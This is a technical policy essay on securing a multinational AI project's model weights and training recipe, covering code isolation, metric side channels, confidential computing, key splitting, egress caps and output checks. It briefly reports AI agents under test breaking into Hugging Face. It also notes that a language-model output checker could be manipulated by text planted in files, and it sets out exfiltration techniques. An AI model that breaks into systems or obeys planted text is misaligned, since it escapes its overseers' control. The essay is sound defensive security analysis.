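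Fireworks AI, another commercial service, divides the work in the same way and reports the same overhead. It also offers a version in which the user's function works on a condensed form of the model's activations instead of probabilities. This allows more kinds of research but reveals more of the model's inner workings.

Even plain probabilities reveal something about the data. A model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to text that appeared many times in its training data, so an engineer could test whether a particular document was in the pretraining data. She could also train the model to reproduce text from pretraining and then prompt it for that text. Isolating her code does not prevent either method, because both use only functions that she needs for her work.

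An isolated function also cannot change how the model itself works. Tinker's update function applies the Adam optimizer, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference*, so a researcher could not use it to test a new optimizer. To test such ideas, the project could give engineers a small open model and let them run any code on it. Results from a small model do not always hold for a large one, but they would show which ideas are worth a reviewer's time.

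| What the engineer wants to try | Least permissive option that allows it |
|---|---|
| New examples or a different learning rate | Fixed job |
| A new way of combining existing losses | Restricted language |
| An original loss function or grader | Isolated user function |
| A new optimizer | Small open model, then reviewed code |
| A new architecture | Small open model, then a request to the pretraining team |

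Most of the post-training team's work falls in the first three rows, so the team would rarely wait for a code review. A pretraining team would spend much more of its time on work in the last two rows. The platform is therefore a better fit for a member that joins to improve post-training than for one that wants its staff to help design the next base model.

A reinforcement learning job that teaches the model to program has to run the programs the model writes, so the platform runs arbitrary code even when the engineer submits none. A team that chooses the training examples can influence what those programs do, and could in principle teach the model to write code that searches the cluster for secrets. The programs therefore need to run in a separate environment with no access to the sealed components.

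OpenAI's experience suggests that adding this kind of isolation late disrupts research. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company then paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company now requires stronger isolation for code written by models and for other untrusted code, and that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was guarding against its own models, but a joint project would need much the same barriers against its staff, and could build them before the first training run.

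### What the results give away

An engineer who submits only honest, fixed jobs can still learn hidden settings from the results, because the metrics she needs to monitor a run depend on everything the platform added.

Run time is a simple case. Her 20,000 examples contain 50 million word fragments. By the rule of thumb used for the pretraining budget, training a model of one trillion weights on them takes 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10⁷, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations. If she knows that her share of the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, she can expect the job to take 750 seconds. It takes 938 seconds, excluding loading time, which she has measured with a tiny job. The extra 188 seconds are enough to train on another 12.5 million fragments. She can conclude that older text makes up a fifth of the job's training text, even though the platform hid that field.

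The platform could round reported times up to the next half-hour, so that 750 and 938 seconds would both appear as 30 minutes. But if she submits ten times as many examples, the two cases take 125 and 156 minutes, which round up to 150 and 180. Rounding makes her use more of her computing allowance but doesn't prevent her from getting the answer.

Loss curves can reveal the learning rate. Under the simplest update rule, a small step lowers the loss on the same examples by about:

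learning rate × (length of the gradient)²

The length of the gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and training software often reports it because a sudden jump is a sign of trouble. If the length is 2 and the loss falls from 2.3000 to 2.2996, the learning rate is the drop in loss divided by the squared length, which is 0.0004 ÷ 4, or 0.0001. She asked for half the default, so the default is 0.0002. The formula is more complicated with the Adam optimizer, but she could still compare the loss curve with runs on an open model whose settings she knows.

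Rounding the loss to two decimal places would hide this change. The platform could also add random noise, but she could average it out by repeating the measurement. If the noise is typically 0.01, averaging 625 repetitions reduces it to 0.0004, the size of the change she is looking for. Limiting near-identical jobs would help, although engineers sometimes have good reasons to repeat a run.

Memory use can reveal the architecture. A standard language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes on for each word fragment. For one trillion weights, layers × width² is about 83 billion. Developers commonly save memory during training by keeping only one such list per layer and recomputing the rest when needed. At two bytes a number, each additional fragment in a batch then takes up 2 × layers × width bytes.

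Suppose the engineer adds 1,000 fragments to a batch and sees total memory use rise by 6.5 gigabytes. Layers × width must then be about 3.25 million. Dividing 83 billion by 3.25 million gives a width of about 25,600, and dividing 3.25 million by the width gives about 127 layers. Many large models use only some of their weights for each fragment, which makes the calculation harder, but an engineer who runs jobs every day would still have plenty of measurements to work with.

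Error messages can reveal parts of the recipe without any calculation. When a Python program fails, its error report normally lists the files and functions it was running and often includes the line that failed. If two blocks of numbers don't fit together, the message may give the dimensions of both. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise that public interfaces to finished models should not reveal sensitive know-how through error messages or accompanying data. The same rule should apply to a joint project's internal platform, because many of the people to guard against are registered users. The platform could show the engineer which of her own entries caused the failure and send the full report to someone cleared to read it.

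Some leaks are hardly worth closing, such as what the loss reveals about the base model's training data. The Polish-law team wanted to know whether that data included much Polish law, and it could find out from the loss at the start of a run, before training has changed the model. Suppose the loss is 1.1 on published statutes and 2.3 on similar text written last week. The model then gives the correct next fragment a typical probability of about 33 per cent in the statutes and 10 per cent in the new text, so the statutes were probably in its training data. A reviewer would likely have told the team this anyway, and hiding the loss would make it very hard to train the model.

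The platform is therefore much better at hiding large bodies of code or data than individual settings. A team can't reconstruct a hundred thousand lines of training code or a terabyte of text from a loss curve, but it may work out a learning rate or a mixing share within a few weeks if it is looking for one. The project would do better to assume that the team knows such numbers from its first month. It can then hide only material that takes more than a few experiments to reconstruct, and loosen the limits on metrics enough for the engineers to do their work.

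## Confidential computing: keeping weights from the host and the administrators

The training platform keeps the weights from the engineers who submit jobs, but not from the administrators who run it. Administrators can read a machine's memory while a job is using the weights, and so can anyone who takes over an administrator's account. Encrypting the stored files does not prevent this, because the chips need the unencrypted weights to run the job.

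Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, the project could avoid decryption by using homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take about 2,500 years.

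### From encrypted memory to a released key

The protection starts in the server's main processor. Normally the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, can read all the memory. In confidential mode, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that neither holds, and it detects tampering with the contents. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program. SGX requires trusting less software, but Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use for complex workloads, so a training cluster would probably protect whole virtual machines.

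GPUs (graphics processors) do most of the calculation and have their own memory. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, and to the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The main processor encrypts the data it sends to the GPU, which decrypts it in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The GPU also switches off its profiling tools, which could otherwise reveal information about the data being processed.

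Protection for the links between GPUs depends on the chip generation. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) list a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. In this mode the GPUs exchange data unencrypted. A reply in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on NVIDIA's developer forum confirmed that a physical attack could expose the data. Eight-GPU Blackwell servers can encrypt these links, so a project that worries about its host should insist on Blackwell.

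Attestation lets the members check which program is running inside the protected area, something encryption alone cannot do. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The hardware then uses a key certified by the manufacturer to sign a report containing the fingerprint. The GPU signs its own report, which includes a random number that the checker has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

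The last step is to release the key that decrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference design:

1. The cluster copies the encrypted weights into the protected area.
2. The program there creates a temporary pair of keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting, and puts the encrypting key in its attestation report.
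3. A key server outside the protected area checks the report against a list of approved programs.
4. If the program is on the list, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights' key, then the weights, and starts work.

An administrator who copies all this traffic cannot decrypt it, because the temporary key never leaves the protected area. The design covers only inference (running a finished model). A training program would also have to encrypt each new checkpoint before writing it to storage.

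Confidential computing replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip makers, who must measure software correctly and keep their signing keys secret. Outsiders can check only part of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Checking a GPU's report also normally relies on NVIDIA's online services, which list the genuine fingerprints and the certificates the company has withdrawn. A project founded to depend less on the United States would therefore still depend on American companies to prove that its own cluster was safe. It could keep local copies of the fingerprints, but would need new ones after every security update.

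### Keeping out administrators, but not authors

Administrators of the storage and network now handle only encrypted data, but those who manage the jobs may still be able to reach unencrypted data. Many clusters start and supervise jobs with Kubernetes, which lets an administrator open a session inside a running job. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns that this also works on a confidential virtual machine and gives the administrator full control there. Memory encryption does not help, because the session is inside the area it protects.

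The researchers address this by giving the key to one attested program rather than to the whole virtual machine, and by disabling the functions that copy the machine's memory to a file. Checking the virtual machine and its GPU took about 1.16 seconds, and checking the program added 0.015 seconds. Some of the researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business. The test hardware forced them to skip part of the normal verification, but even if the full check took several times as long, it would hardly matter for a job that runs for hours.

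The programmer who writes the approved program is much harder to keep out. The program has to read the weights to use them, so the programmer can extract them by adding a line that copies them into a log. Attestation would still succeed, because it confirms that the approved program is running but cannot show that the program is harmless. Whether a researcher can get at the weights therefore depends largely on who approves that researcher's code.

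Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code. Whoever compiles it could still add code that isn't in the source, so each party should build the program independently and check that the result is identical to the one in use. This requires a build process that always gives the same output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a small, general-purpose program that rarely needs to change.

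The program that runs a finished model can realistically be small and stable, but training code changes all the time. If reviewers from all eight states had to read the engineers' 60 changes a week, the reviews would take 240 hours a week, or the work of six full-time people. A more basic difficulty is that the pretraining code is part of the recipe, so if all eight states have to read it before they trust it with the weights, every member sees what the project wanted to hide.

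One way round this is to split the program in two. A small outer part, which all eight states read and build, holds the key and controls every file, connection and result that leaves the protected area. The inner part contains the confidential training code, and only reviewers from its own compartment read it. This code can calculate with the weights but cannot open files or connections. The members then only need to be sure that the outer part is secure, whatever the inner code does.

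The outer part would still have to limit the size of the results, since the inner code could hide secrets in them. This design is inferred from systems that run finished models, and dividing existing training software this cleanly would take a lot of engineering. The division would be easiest for the post-training team, whose own loss functions can run entirely outside the protected area, as they do on Tinker.

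The list of approved programs needs as much protection as the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key can in effect decrypt the model by adding their own program. If the project replaces the outer part to fix a security hole, the old version also stays approved until someone removes its fingerprint from the list. Until then, an attacker could start the old version, receive the key and use the hole to extract the weights.

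### Splitting the key among eight states

If the host state ran the only key server, it would control both the machines and the key. Moving the server to another member would let that member stop the project. The members can avoid both problems by splitting the key so that any five of the eight states can release it together, but no fewer.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several parties. In the simplest case, two states must work together to recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws a line whose height at zero is 7, such as 7 + 3*x*, and gives one state its height at 1, which is 10, and the other its height at 2, which is 13. Together the states can draw the line and read off the 7. Either state alone has only one point, and lines through that point can have any height at zero.

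To require five states, the method uses a curve with four random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴

State 1 receives *f*(1) as its share, state 2 receives *f*(2), and so on up to state 8. Any five points determine the curve. If states 1 to 5 combine their shares, *s*₁ to *s*₅, they can calculate:

key = 5*s*₁ − 10*s*₂ + 10*s*₃ − 5*s*₄ + *s*₅

Other groups of five use different multipliers. In practice, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so any four shares fit every possible key equally well.

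The states must combine their shares inside the protected area, because on an ordinary computer the owner would get the key. Each state runs its own key server at home, with its own list of approved programs. The protected program sends its attestation report to all eight servers. Each server that has the program on its list encrypts its share for that program, which reconstructs the key once it has five shares. A protected program should also generate and split the key, so that nobody can keep a copy of it.

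According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's levels 4 and 5 require a key that a TEE generates and stores. Sending shares of the key abroad does not strictly follow this rule, but no state outside the cluster has the whole key. The shares also serve as a backup. If the key existed only in protected memory, a power cut would erase it and leave the model permanently locked.

The number of states required is a compromise between secrecy, vetoes and reliability. The last column below assumes that each state's server is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

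| States needed for release | States that can block it by refusing | Time per year when too few servers are working |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Under a second |
| 5 | 4 | About 20 seconds |
| 7 | 2 | About a day |
| 8 | 1 | About 28 days |

With a threshold of five, a host that seizes the cluster and its own key server has one share and needs four more. No single state has a veto, but five states together could approve a program that gave the weights to them and not to the other three. A treaty could require seven votes to approve new software, but states would have to follow that rule voluntarily, because any five servers could still release the key.

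The project could make the higher number binding by splitting the key seven ways from the start. Machines that already hold the key could pass it to replacements running identical software, so that the work isn't interrupted. The members' shares would then be needed only for new software or after a complete shutdown, when a day's delay matters less. A threshold of six or seven seems better than five if the members fear being left out more than a standstill.

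Splitting the key gives little protection if the host seizes a cluster that is already running, because the key is already in the protected memory. The approved program could therefore be designed to stop after about a day's worth of training steps unless enough states renewed its permission. Counting steps is safer than counting hours because the host may be able to tamper with the machine's clock.

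The host also has its own veto, because it can switch off the electricity. The other seven members could keep encrypted checkpoints at home and continue elsewhere if they had enough chips. But a member could keep its copy, hoping to decrypt it years later, and any group with enough shares could leave with a working model. The project would need new keys and shares whenever a member withdrew.

### The cost in speed

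The best figures for recent chips come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They ran each workload on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off, and kept the disks and model the same, so the comparison itself is fair.

For training, they measured how long one step took:

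| Model | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown | A 90-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 102 days |
| About 43 billion weights, only some used for each word fragment | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 100 days |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 112 days |

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure is a 10 to 13 per cent increase in training time, which adds 9 to 12 days to a 90-day run. That range excludes the 8-bit test, even though developers use 8-bit arithmetic to save time on large runs. In this test, 8-bit arithmetic was slightly slower than 16-bit even without protection, so the software was probably not well tuned for it. The 24 per cent slowdown in the 8-bit test is therefore better read as a sign of risk than as a forecast.

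They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and found almost no effect on the calculations themselves. Their other measurements suggest that this cannot be the full explanation. On four GPUs, the standard operation for combining results ran at 185 gigabytes a second without encryption and 156 with it, so encryption makes the operation take about 19 per cent longer. A run that did nothing else would slow down by 19 per cent, which is less than the 24 per cent in the 8-bit test. Small transfers took about four times as long with encryption, which may account for some of the difference.

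The performance loss can be much smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid tested a model with 229 billion weights. When it wrote answers of 2,048 word fragments, the loss was about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. With answers of 256 fragments, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14 per cent, because the GPUs exchange much more data while reading a request than while writing each fragment of the answer. This matters for the post-training team because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many answers.

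Software can affect the loss of speed more than hardware does. The processor controls the GPU through a stream of commands, and encryption added about 12 microseconds to each. In a test on a small model, each round of word fragments needed about 185 commands, so encryption lengthened the round from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and triggering them together avoids most of this delay. A single GPU lost 34 to 39 per cent of its output with standard software that also made it wait for the processor to collect each result. With modified software, the typical loss was about 1 per cent or less.

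This helps to explain why earlier studies disagree. Chrapek and colleagues found that the H100 lost 4 to 8 per cent of its output, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, reported larger gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models on one H100. They divided the difference by the slower speed, so the falls from the original speed were about 15 and 17.5 per cent. They had also switched off Secure Boot, one of the checks on a machine's start-up software, so their security configuration was incomplete. Schambach and colleagues reported overheads of 35 to 63 per cent for a small model on an H200, which also shrank as the batches grew. A joint project should expect losses near the lower figures only if it has engineers to tune the software.

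Neither the Blackwell study nor that of Chrapek and colleagues establishes the overhead of confidential training across thousands of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, or how long attestation and starting the protected machines take. They do explain why that traffic could be a serious problem. On an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go through the main processor, over an encrypted connection that carried at most about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

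As a rough example, suppose each GPU normally exchanges data with other servers at 50 gigabytes a second and spends 9 days of a 90-day run waiting for these transfers. At 10 gigabytes a second, it would wait 45 days, and the run would take 126. Scheduling transfers to run during calculation could avoid some of the wait, but slower transfers would be harder to fit in this way. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard, TDISP, to restore direct transfers inside the protected area, although their equipment did not yet support it. The members should therefore ask for a test on at least several dozen connected servers before ordering a cluster.

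Protection would need to cover pretraining as well as the later stages, because the host of a joint project would otherwise have three months to copy the base weights. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading run in 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, so a 13 per cent increase in training time would add about $860 million if costs rose in proportion. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a cheaper alternative of training on carefully secured but ordinary machines, then encrypting the finished weights and destroying the unencrypted copy. This would be reasonable for a company that owned its own building, but not for a joint project whose host could copy the weights before they were encrypted.

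### When the host can open the machines

The protections are designed mainly against an operator who attacks through software. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that need physical access. The best known is TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek reports that it let the researchers extract secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports, from areas protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. With those signing keys, an attacker could also run work on NVIDIA GPUs without protection while making it appear protected.

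Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) replied that such physical attacks remain outside what the company's products are meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and said the company planned no fix. The companies responded similarly to other findings, including two described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

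| Finding | Access needed | Guarantee at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Secrecy of protected memory; reliability of attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Physical access to the server | Secrecy of SGX-protected data, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Memory aliasing on SEV-SNP | Physical access to the motherboard and high system privileges | Secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines | AMD: out of scope; no fix planned |
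| Flaws in SEV firmware | Physical access | Control of AMD's security processor | AMD: out of scope, but it issued updates from December 2025 |

Some attacks require no physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that gave a malicious operator full access to protected memory on AMD servers and the ability to forge attestation reports. In the same year, researchers reported that an operator could infer some data from machines protected by TDX. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the protected area can prevent this if its programmers follow the company's guidance. Such flaws are easier to tolerate than physical ones if the manufacturer or the programmers can correct them, although a host that learned of one early could exploit it before it was fixed.

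Excluding physical attacks makes some sense for a commercial cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry definition under which the aim is to make the platform owner's access no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". A cloud company that broke into its customers' machines would risk its whole business for one customer's data. A host state, however, could be seeking a model worth billions, and would have laboratories, secrecy laws and years of undisturbed access to the building. RAND's levels 4 and 5 call for a TEE with protection against physical attacks, so processors whose makers exclude such attacks do not meet that requirement on their own.

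Splitting the key does not solve this problem. If the host can forge an attestation report, the other states' servers will receive a valid signature and an approved fingerprint, and will send their shares to a machine that the host can read. This is true whether the threshold is five states or all eight. The members could register the identity of every chip before installation and refuse reports from any other chip. This would stop someone from using a compromised chip in another country, but it would not stop the host, which has the registered chips.

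The members therefore need physical control as well. They could inspect the servers on delivery, lock them in enclosures that cut the power when opened, and have guards from several member states watch the machine rooms. These measures would make secret theft much harder, but they would not stop the host's police from forcing their way in. If the guards raised the alarm, the other members could refuse to renew the program's permission, though they could not get back any weights the host had already extracted.

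Another option is to divide the model between two host states, with half of the layers in each. A host that broke into its own machines would get only half the model. In the example, pretraining on 20 trillion word fragments in 90 days means processing about 2.6 million a second. If each layer passes on 25,600 numbers per fragment, at two bytes each, one site would have to send about 130 gigabytes of activations a second, and the other would have to send back gradients at the same rate. High-capacity optical fibre can carry this, but it could also carry half of the one-terabyte model out of the building in about four seconds.

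## Limiting what leaves the cluster

A project that keeps all its machines in one place doesn't need a fast link to another site. Its staff mostly want training curves, scores and text, which are tiny compared with the weights. The project can therefore set a very low egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the cluster in a given time.

### Where the cap sits and who may lift it

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could build such a cap to reach the top level of RAND's scheme. The preliminary draft puts every machine that handles the weights inside a "weight enclave". Staff work on a larger network around the enclave, and that network has no connection to the outside world. Hardware enforces the cap on the enclave's outgoing connection, so an intruder who takes over the software inside still can't exceed it. The draft also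 forbids direct network links between enclaves, which would rule out dividing the model between two host states.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the rate limit to each organisation, which should base it on the size of its model and how long stealing the model should take. They assume that the model is much larger than the results staff need. If the eight members have 320 staff between them and choose 10 kilobytes (kB) a second, they can export 864 megabytes (MB) a day. That is 2.7 MB per person per day, or about 900 pages of text. This is plenty for reading, but someone exporting raw activations, at 51 kB per layer for each word fragment, would soon use it up. Where a job produces more data, the draft suggests processing it inside the enclave first, for example by averaging the results or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

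The members will also want to use the finished model at home, which takes far more bandwidth. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an average user generates ten pages of text a day. A million users would then receive 30 gigabytes (GB) a day, and a thief who could use that whole allowance could copy out the one-terabyte model in 33 days.

One proposal would serve many users while tightly capping how much data leaves the cluster. In Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a weak model outside the cluster writes the reply, and a strong model inside answers only yes-or-no questions about the weak model's attempt. On problems that the weak model had failed but a stronger one could solve, ten answers enabled it to solve between 7 and 72 per cent, depending on the test. Much of this gain did not come from the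 strong model. On school mathematics problems the rate was 23 per cent, against 19 per cent when the weak model answered its own questions. The strong model was also given the correct solutions, so the method is far from replacing normal access.

Some legitimate transfers would take too long under the cap. The members may want to store encrypted checkpoints abroad, and a full 12-terabyte checkpoint would take 38 years to send at 10 kB a second. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving such data on encrypted physical media. A joint project could require as many states to approve a shipment as to approve new software, and have staff from two states carry the disks. No administrator should be able to raise the cap just by logging in, because a thief who took over that administrator's account could then raise it too.

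The cap limits only the data sent over the network cable, so the project also has to seal the machines' ports and search people for memory cards on the way out. Neither measure stops a host state that opens the machines itself.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began to use egress limits. In May 2025 it called these controls preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker inside its systems would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. The limits had an early benefit because they made staff find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic still had to remove exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, and a joint project would probably accumulate these faster, since each member could ask for its own. The protections also did not cover insiders who can obtain access to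 systems that process the weights, the category closest to a joint project's engineers.

Anthropic has since moved towards cutting the outside connection entirely. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its safety roadmap, it had built prototype environments with no outside connection, mainly to test how much they reduce productivity, and planned to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future.

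### How long a theft would take

The table assumes that a thief can use the entire cap, day and night.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 MB a second | At 10 kB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| The weights at 1.15 bits each | 144 GB | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| The weights at 0.1 bits each | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 14.5 days |
| A smaller model with 10 billion weights | 10 GB | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
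| A description of the recipe | 50 kB | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds |

At the slower rate, the project will probably have replaced the model before the thief has finished copying it, so a rate limit can protect the weights. It does almost nothing for the recipe, which is only 50 kB, or about 17 pages. To make copying the recipe take 3.2 years as well, the project would have to reduce the cap to 43 bytes a day, which is less than a line of text.

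Compression weakens the protection for weights. Developers already store weights with fewer digits to make models cheaper to run, but they need a format that chips can use quickly. A thief does not, and can take a much cruder copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion word fragments, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The saving in the example is about sevenfold, because the project already stores each weight in 8 bits.

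The figure of 0.1 bits per weight is much less certain. Brown and colleagues project it for a model with 70 billion weights because the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, but that doesn't establish that the repaired model would work well. If it did, and the same held for a trillion weights, sending the compressed model out under a cap of 10 kB a second would take only about two weeks.

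A thief may also need only part of the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, but they did not test this. The assumption probably holds for a random half of the layers, but it fails for the post-training team's add-on if the project starts from a public base model, because anyone can download the rest. A 5 GB add-on could be copied out in six days under the cap. A member that already had an old checkpoint would need only the changes since then. A project also usually trains several smaller models for testing, and the cap gives them little protection.

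The project can slow a thief down further by controlling the form of the data as well as the amount. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats, content quotas and a rule that every message leaving the server must match a request that came in. The thief then has to hide the weights inside ordinary results. Brown and colleagues calculate the time this takes as:

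days = compressed size ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share that can hide stolen data)

Suppose a member state uses all 40 of its accounts, each receives 2.7 MB a day, and a tenth of that can carry hidden data. The state gets 10.8 MB of weights a day. At that rate, stealing the 12.5 GB version takes 3.2 years and the 144 GB version 36 years. With a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, a 14.5-day theft would succeed 86 per cent of the time and a 3.2-year theft about once in 100,000 attempts. The longer theft is more likely to succeed than this suggests, because a trick that fools the monitoring software on the first day will probably fool it on the hundredth.

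The project can make it harder to hide data in the text leaving the enclave by checking that the text came from the model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, and the company now signs all the tokens (word fragments) in its internal traffic. A check like this would not catch an engineer who trained the model to write secrets into its answers.

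### Checking results before they leave

Since the cap can't stop a short secret from leaving, a person or program has to check the contents of the results. Secure facilities for health, tax and census data have long done this. As at OpenSAFELY, trained staff check tables and charts before releasing them, and a second person often repeats the check. They look for numbers based on very few people (a minimum of around ten is common) and for totals that one large company dominates. Software can apply such rules to simple tables, but people usually decide about unusual charts and fitted models, and researchers may wait several days for an answer.

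These checks fail in known ways. If a researcher releases a count of 112 patients in a district and later a count of 111 for the same district without one village, both tables pass, but subtracting them reveals that the village has one patient. To catch this, a checker would have to compare each request with everything released before. Files can also contain hidden data. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a routine information request with a spreadsheet that included a hidden worksheet listing about 9,500 officers and staff.

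Having people check every result would stop the post-training team from working. If each of the 12 engineers runs ten jobs a day and two people each spend ten minutes checking every result, the checks take 40 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. The project could instead use two kinds of check. Software would check results that go to an engineer's screen inside the project's offices. It would accept only expected types of data, redraw charts from the numbers and strip out everything else. People would check the much smaller number of files that staff want to take home.

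The second group of files is difficult to review, whichever member state the reviewer comes from. A reviewer from another state can check a file's size and format without understanding it, but would learn the team's methods by judging its contents, as in code review. A reviewer from the team's own state would not expose the methods to another state, but has a reason to let everything through.

Here too, the project would do better to employ its own reviewers, ideally on long contracts that bar them from returning to a national laboratory for some time afterwards. It could also delay the release of files, since a paper on a method the project no longer uses needs less scrutiny than notes written this week.

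The project could also use a language model inside the protected area to check outgoing files. The model could compare each file with the sealed recipe, return only "release" or "refuse", and then retain neither the file nor the recipe. All eight states could inspect the model's instructions without seeing the files. But a team could put text in a file to manipulate the model, or hide secret information in a code that the model doesn't detect.

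Refusals can leak information as well, whether a person or a model makes them. An engineer who wants to know the default learning rate could submit two notes, one giving it as 0.0002 and the other as 0.0003. If the reviewer blocks only the true statement, the engineer learns which value is correct. Reviewers therefore have to refuse by subject, blocking every statement about the default learning rate, including the wrong ones.

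### Copying the model through its answers

Output checks screen for pieces of the recipe or the weights, so they would usually let through the model's ordinary answers, which the team needs for its work. A member state could collect these answers and train its own model to imitate them, a process called distillation. It would need a base model and chips at home, but not access to the project's weights.

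In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a public model of 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger R1 model. The smaller model then scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the same small model instead, it reached only 47 per cent. A narrow skill can need far fewer examples. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere raised another 32-billion-weight model from 27 to 50 per cent on the same competition by training it on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model.

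Mathematics is a favourable case for distillation because the small models had already learned much of it and mainly needed examples of how to work through a long problem. Brown and colleagues note that models copied through queries usually perform much worse than the originals, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. A departing member who used distillation would probably reproduce particular skills well and the model's general knowledge badly.

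Commercial developers have not managed to stop people from extracting information from models they put online. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, as saying that there was no reliable way to put a model online and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation.

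An egress limit helps less here than it does with weights. If each answer with its reasoning takes up 20 kB, 800,000 answers come to 16 GB. Sending them out would take 18.5 days at 10 kB a second, or about five months if the team of 40 could use only its one-eighth share of the cap. At that slower rate, the 1,000 worked solutions would take less than five hours.

The project could also set query quotas, which limit how many answers a person or team may read. A quota should count word fragments rather than queries, because a person can request a hundred answers in one query. It should also apply to each member's staff as a group, or the 40 could split the collecting among themselves. The testers need only a small quota if software scores most answers inside the enclave. The 15 example writers are harder to restrict. If each reads 100 answers a day, the group reads 1,500. At that rate it would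 need more than two years to collect 800,000 answers, but it would have 1,000 by the end of the first day.

Hiding the model's reasoning would make its answers less useful for distillation, since both mathematics experiments relied on worked reasoning. But an engineer who wants to know why the model misreads a Polish statute needs to see how it reached its answer. The platform could show the reasoning only for answers that a grader has marked as wrong. Those are the answers the team needs to fix, and they are the least useful for training a copy.

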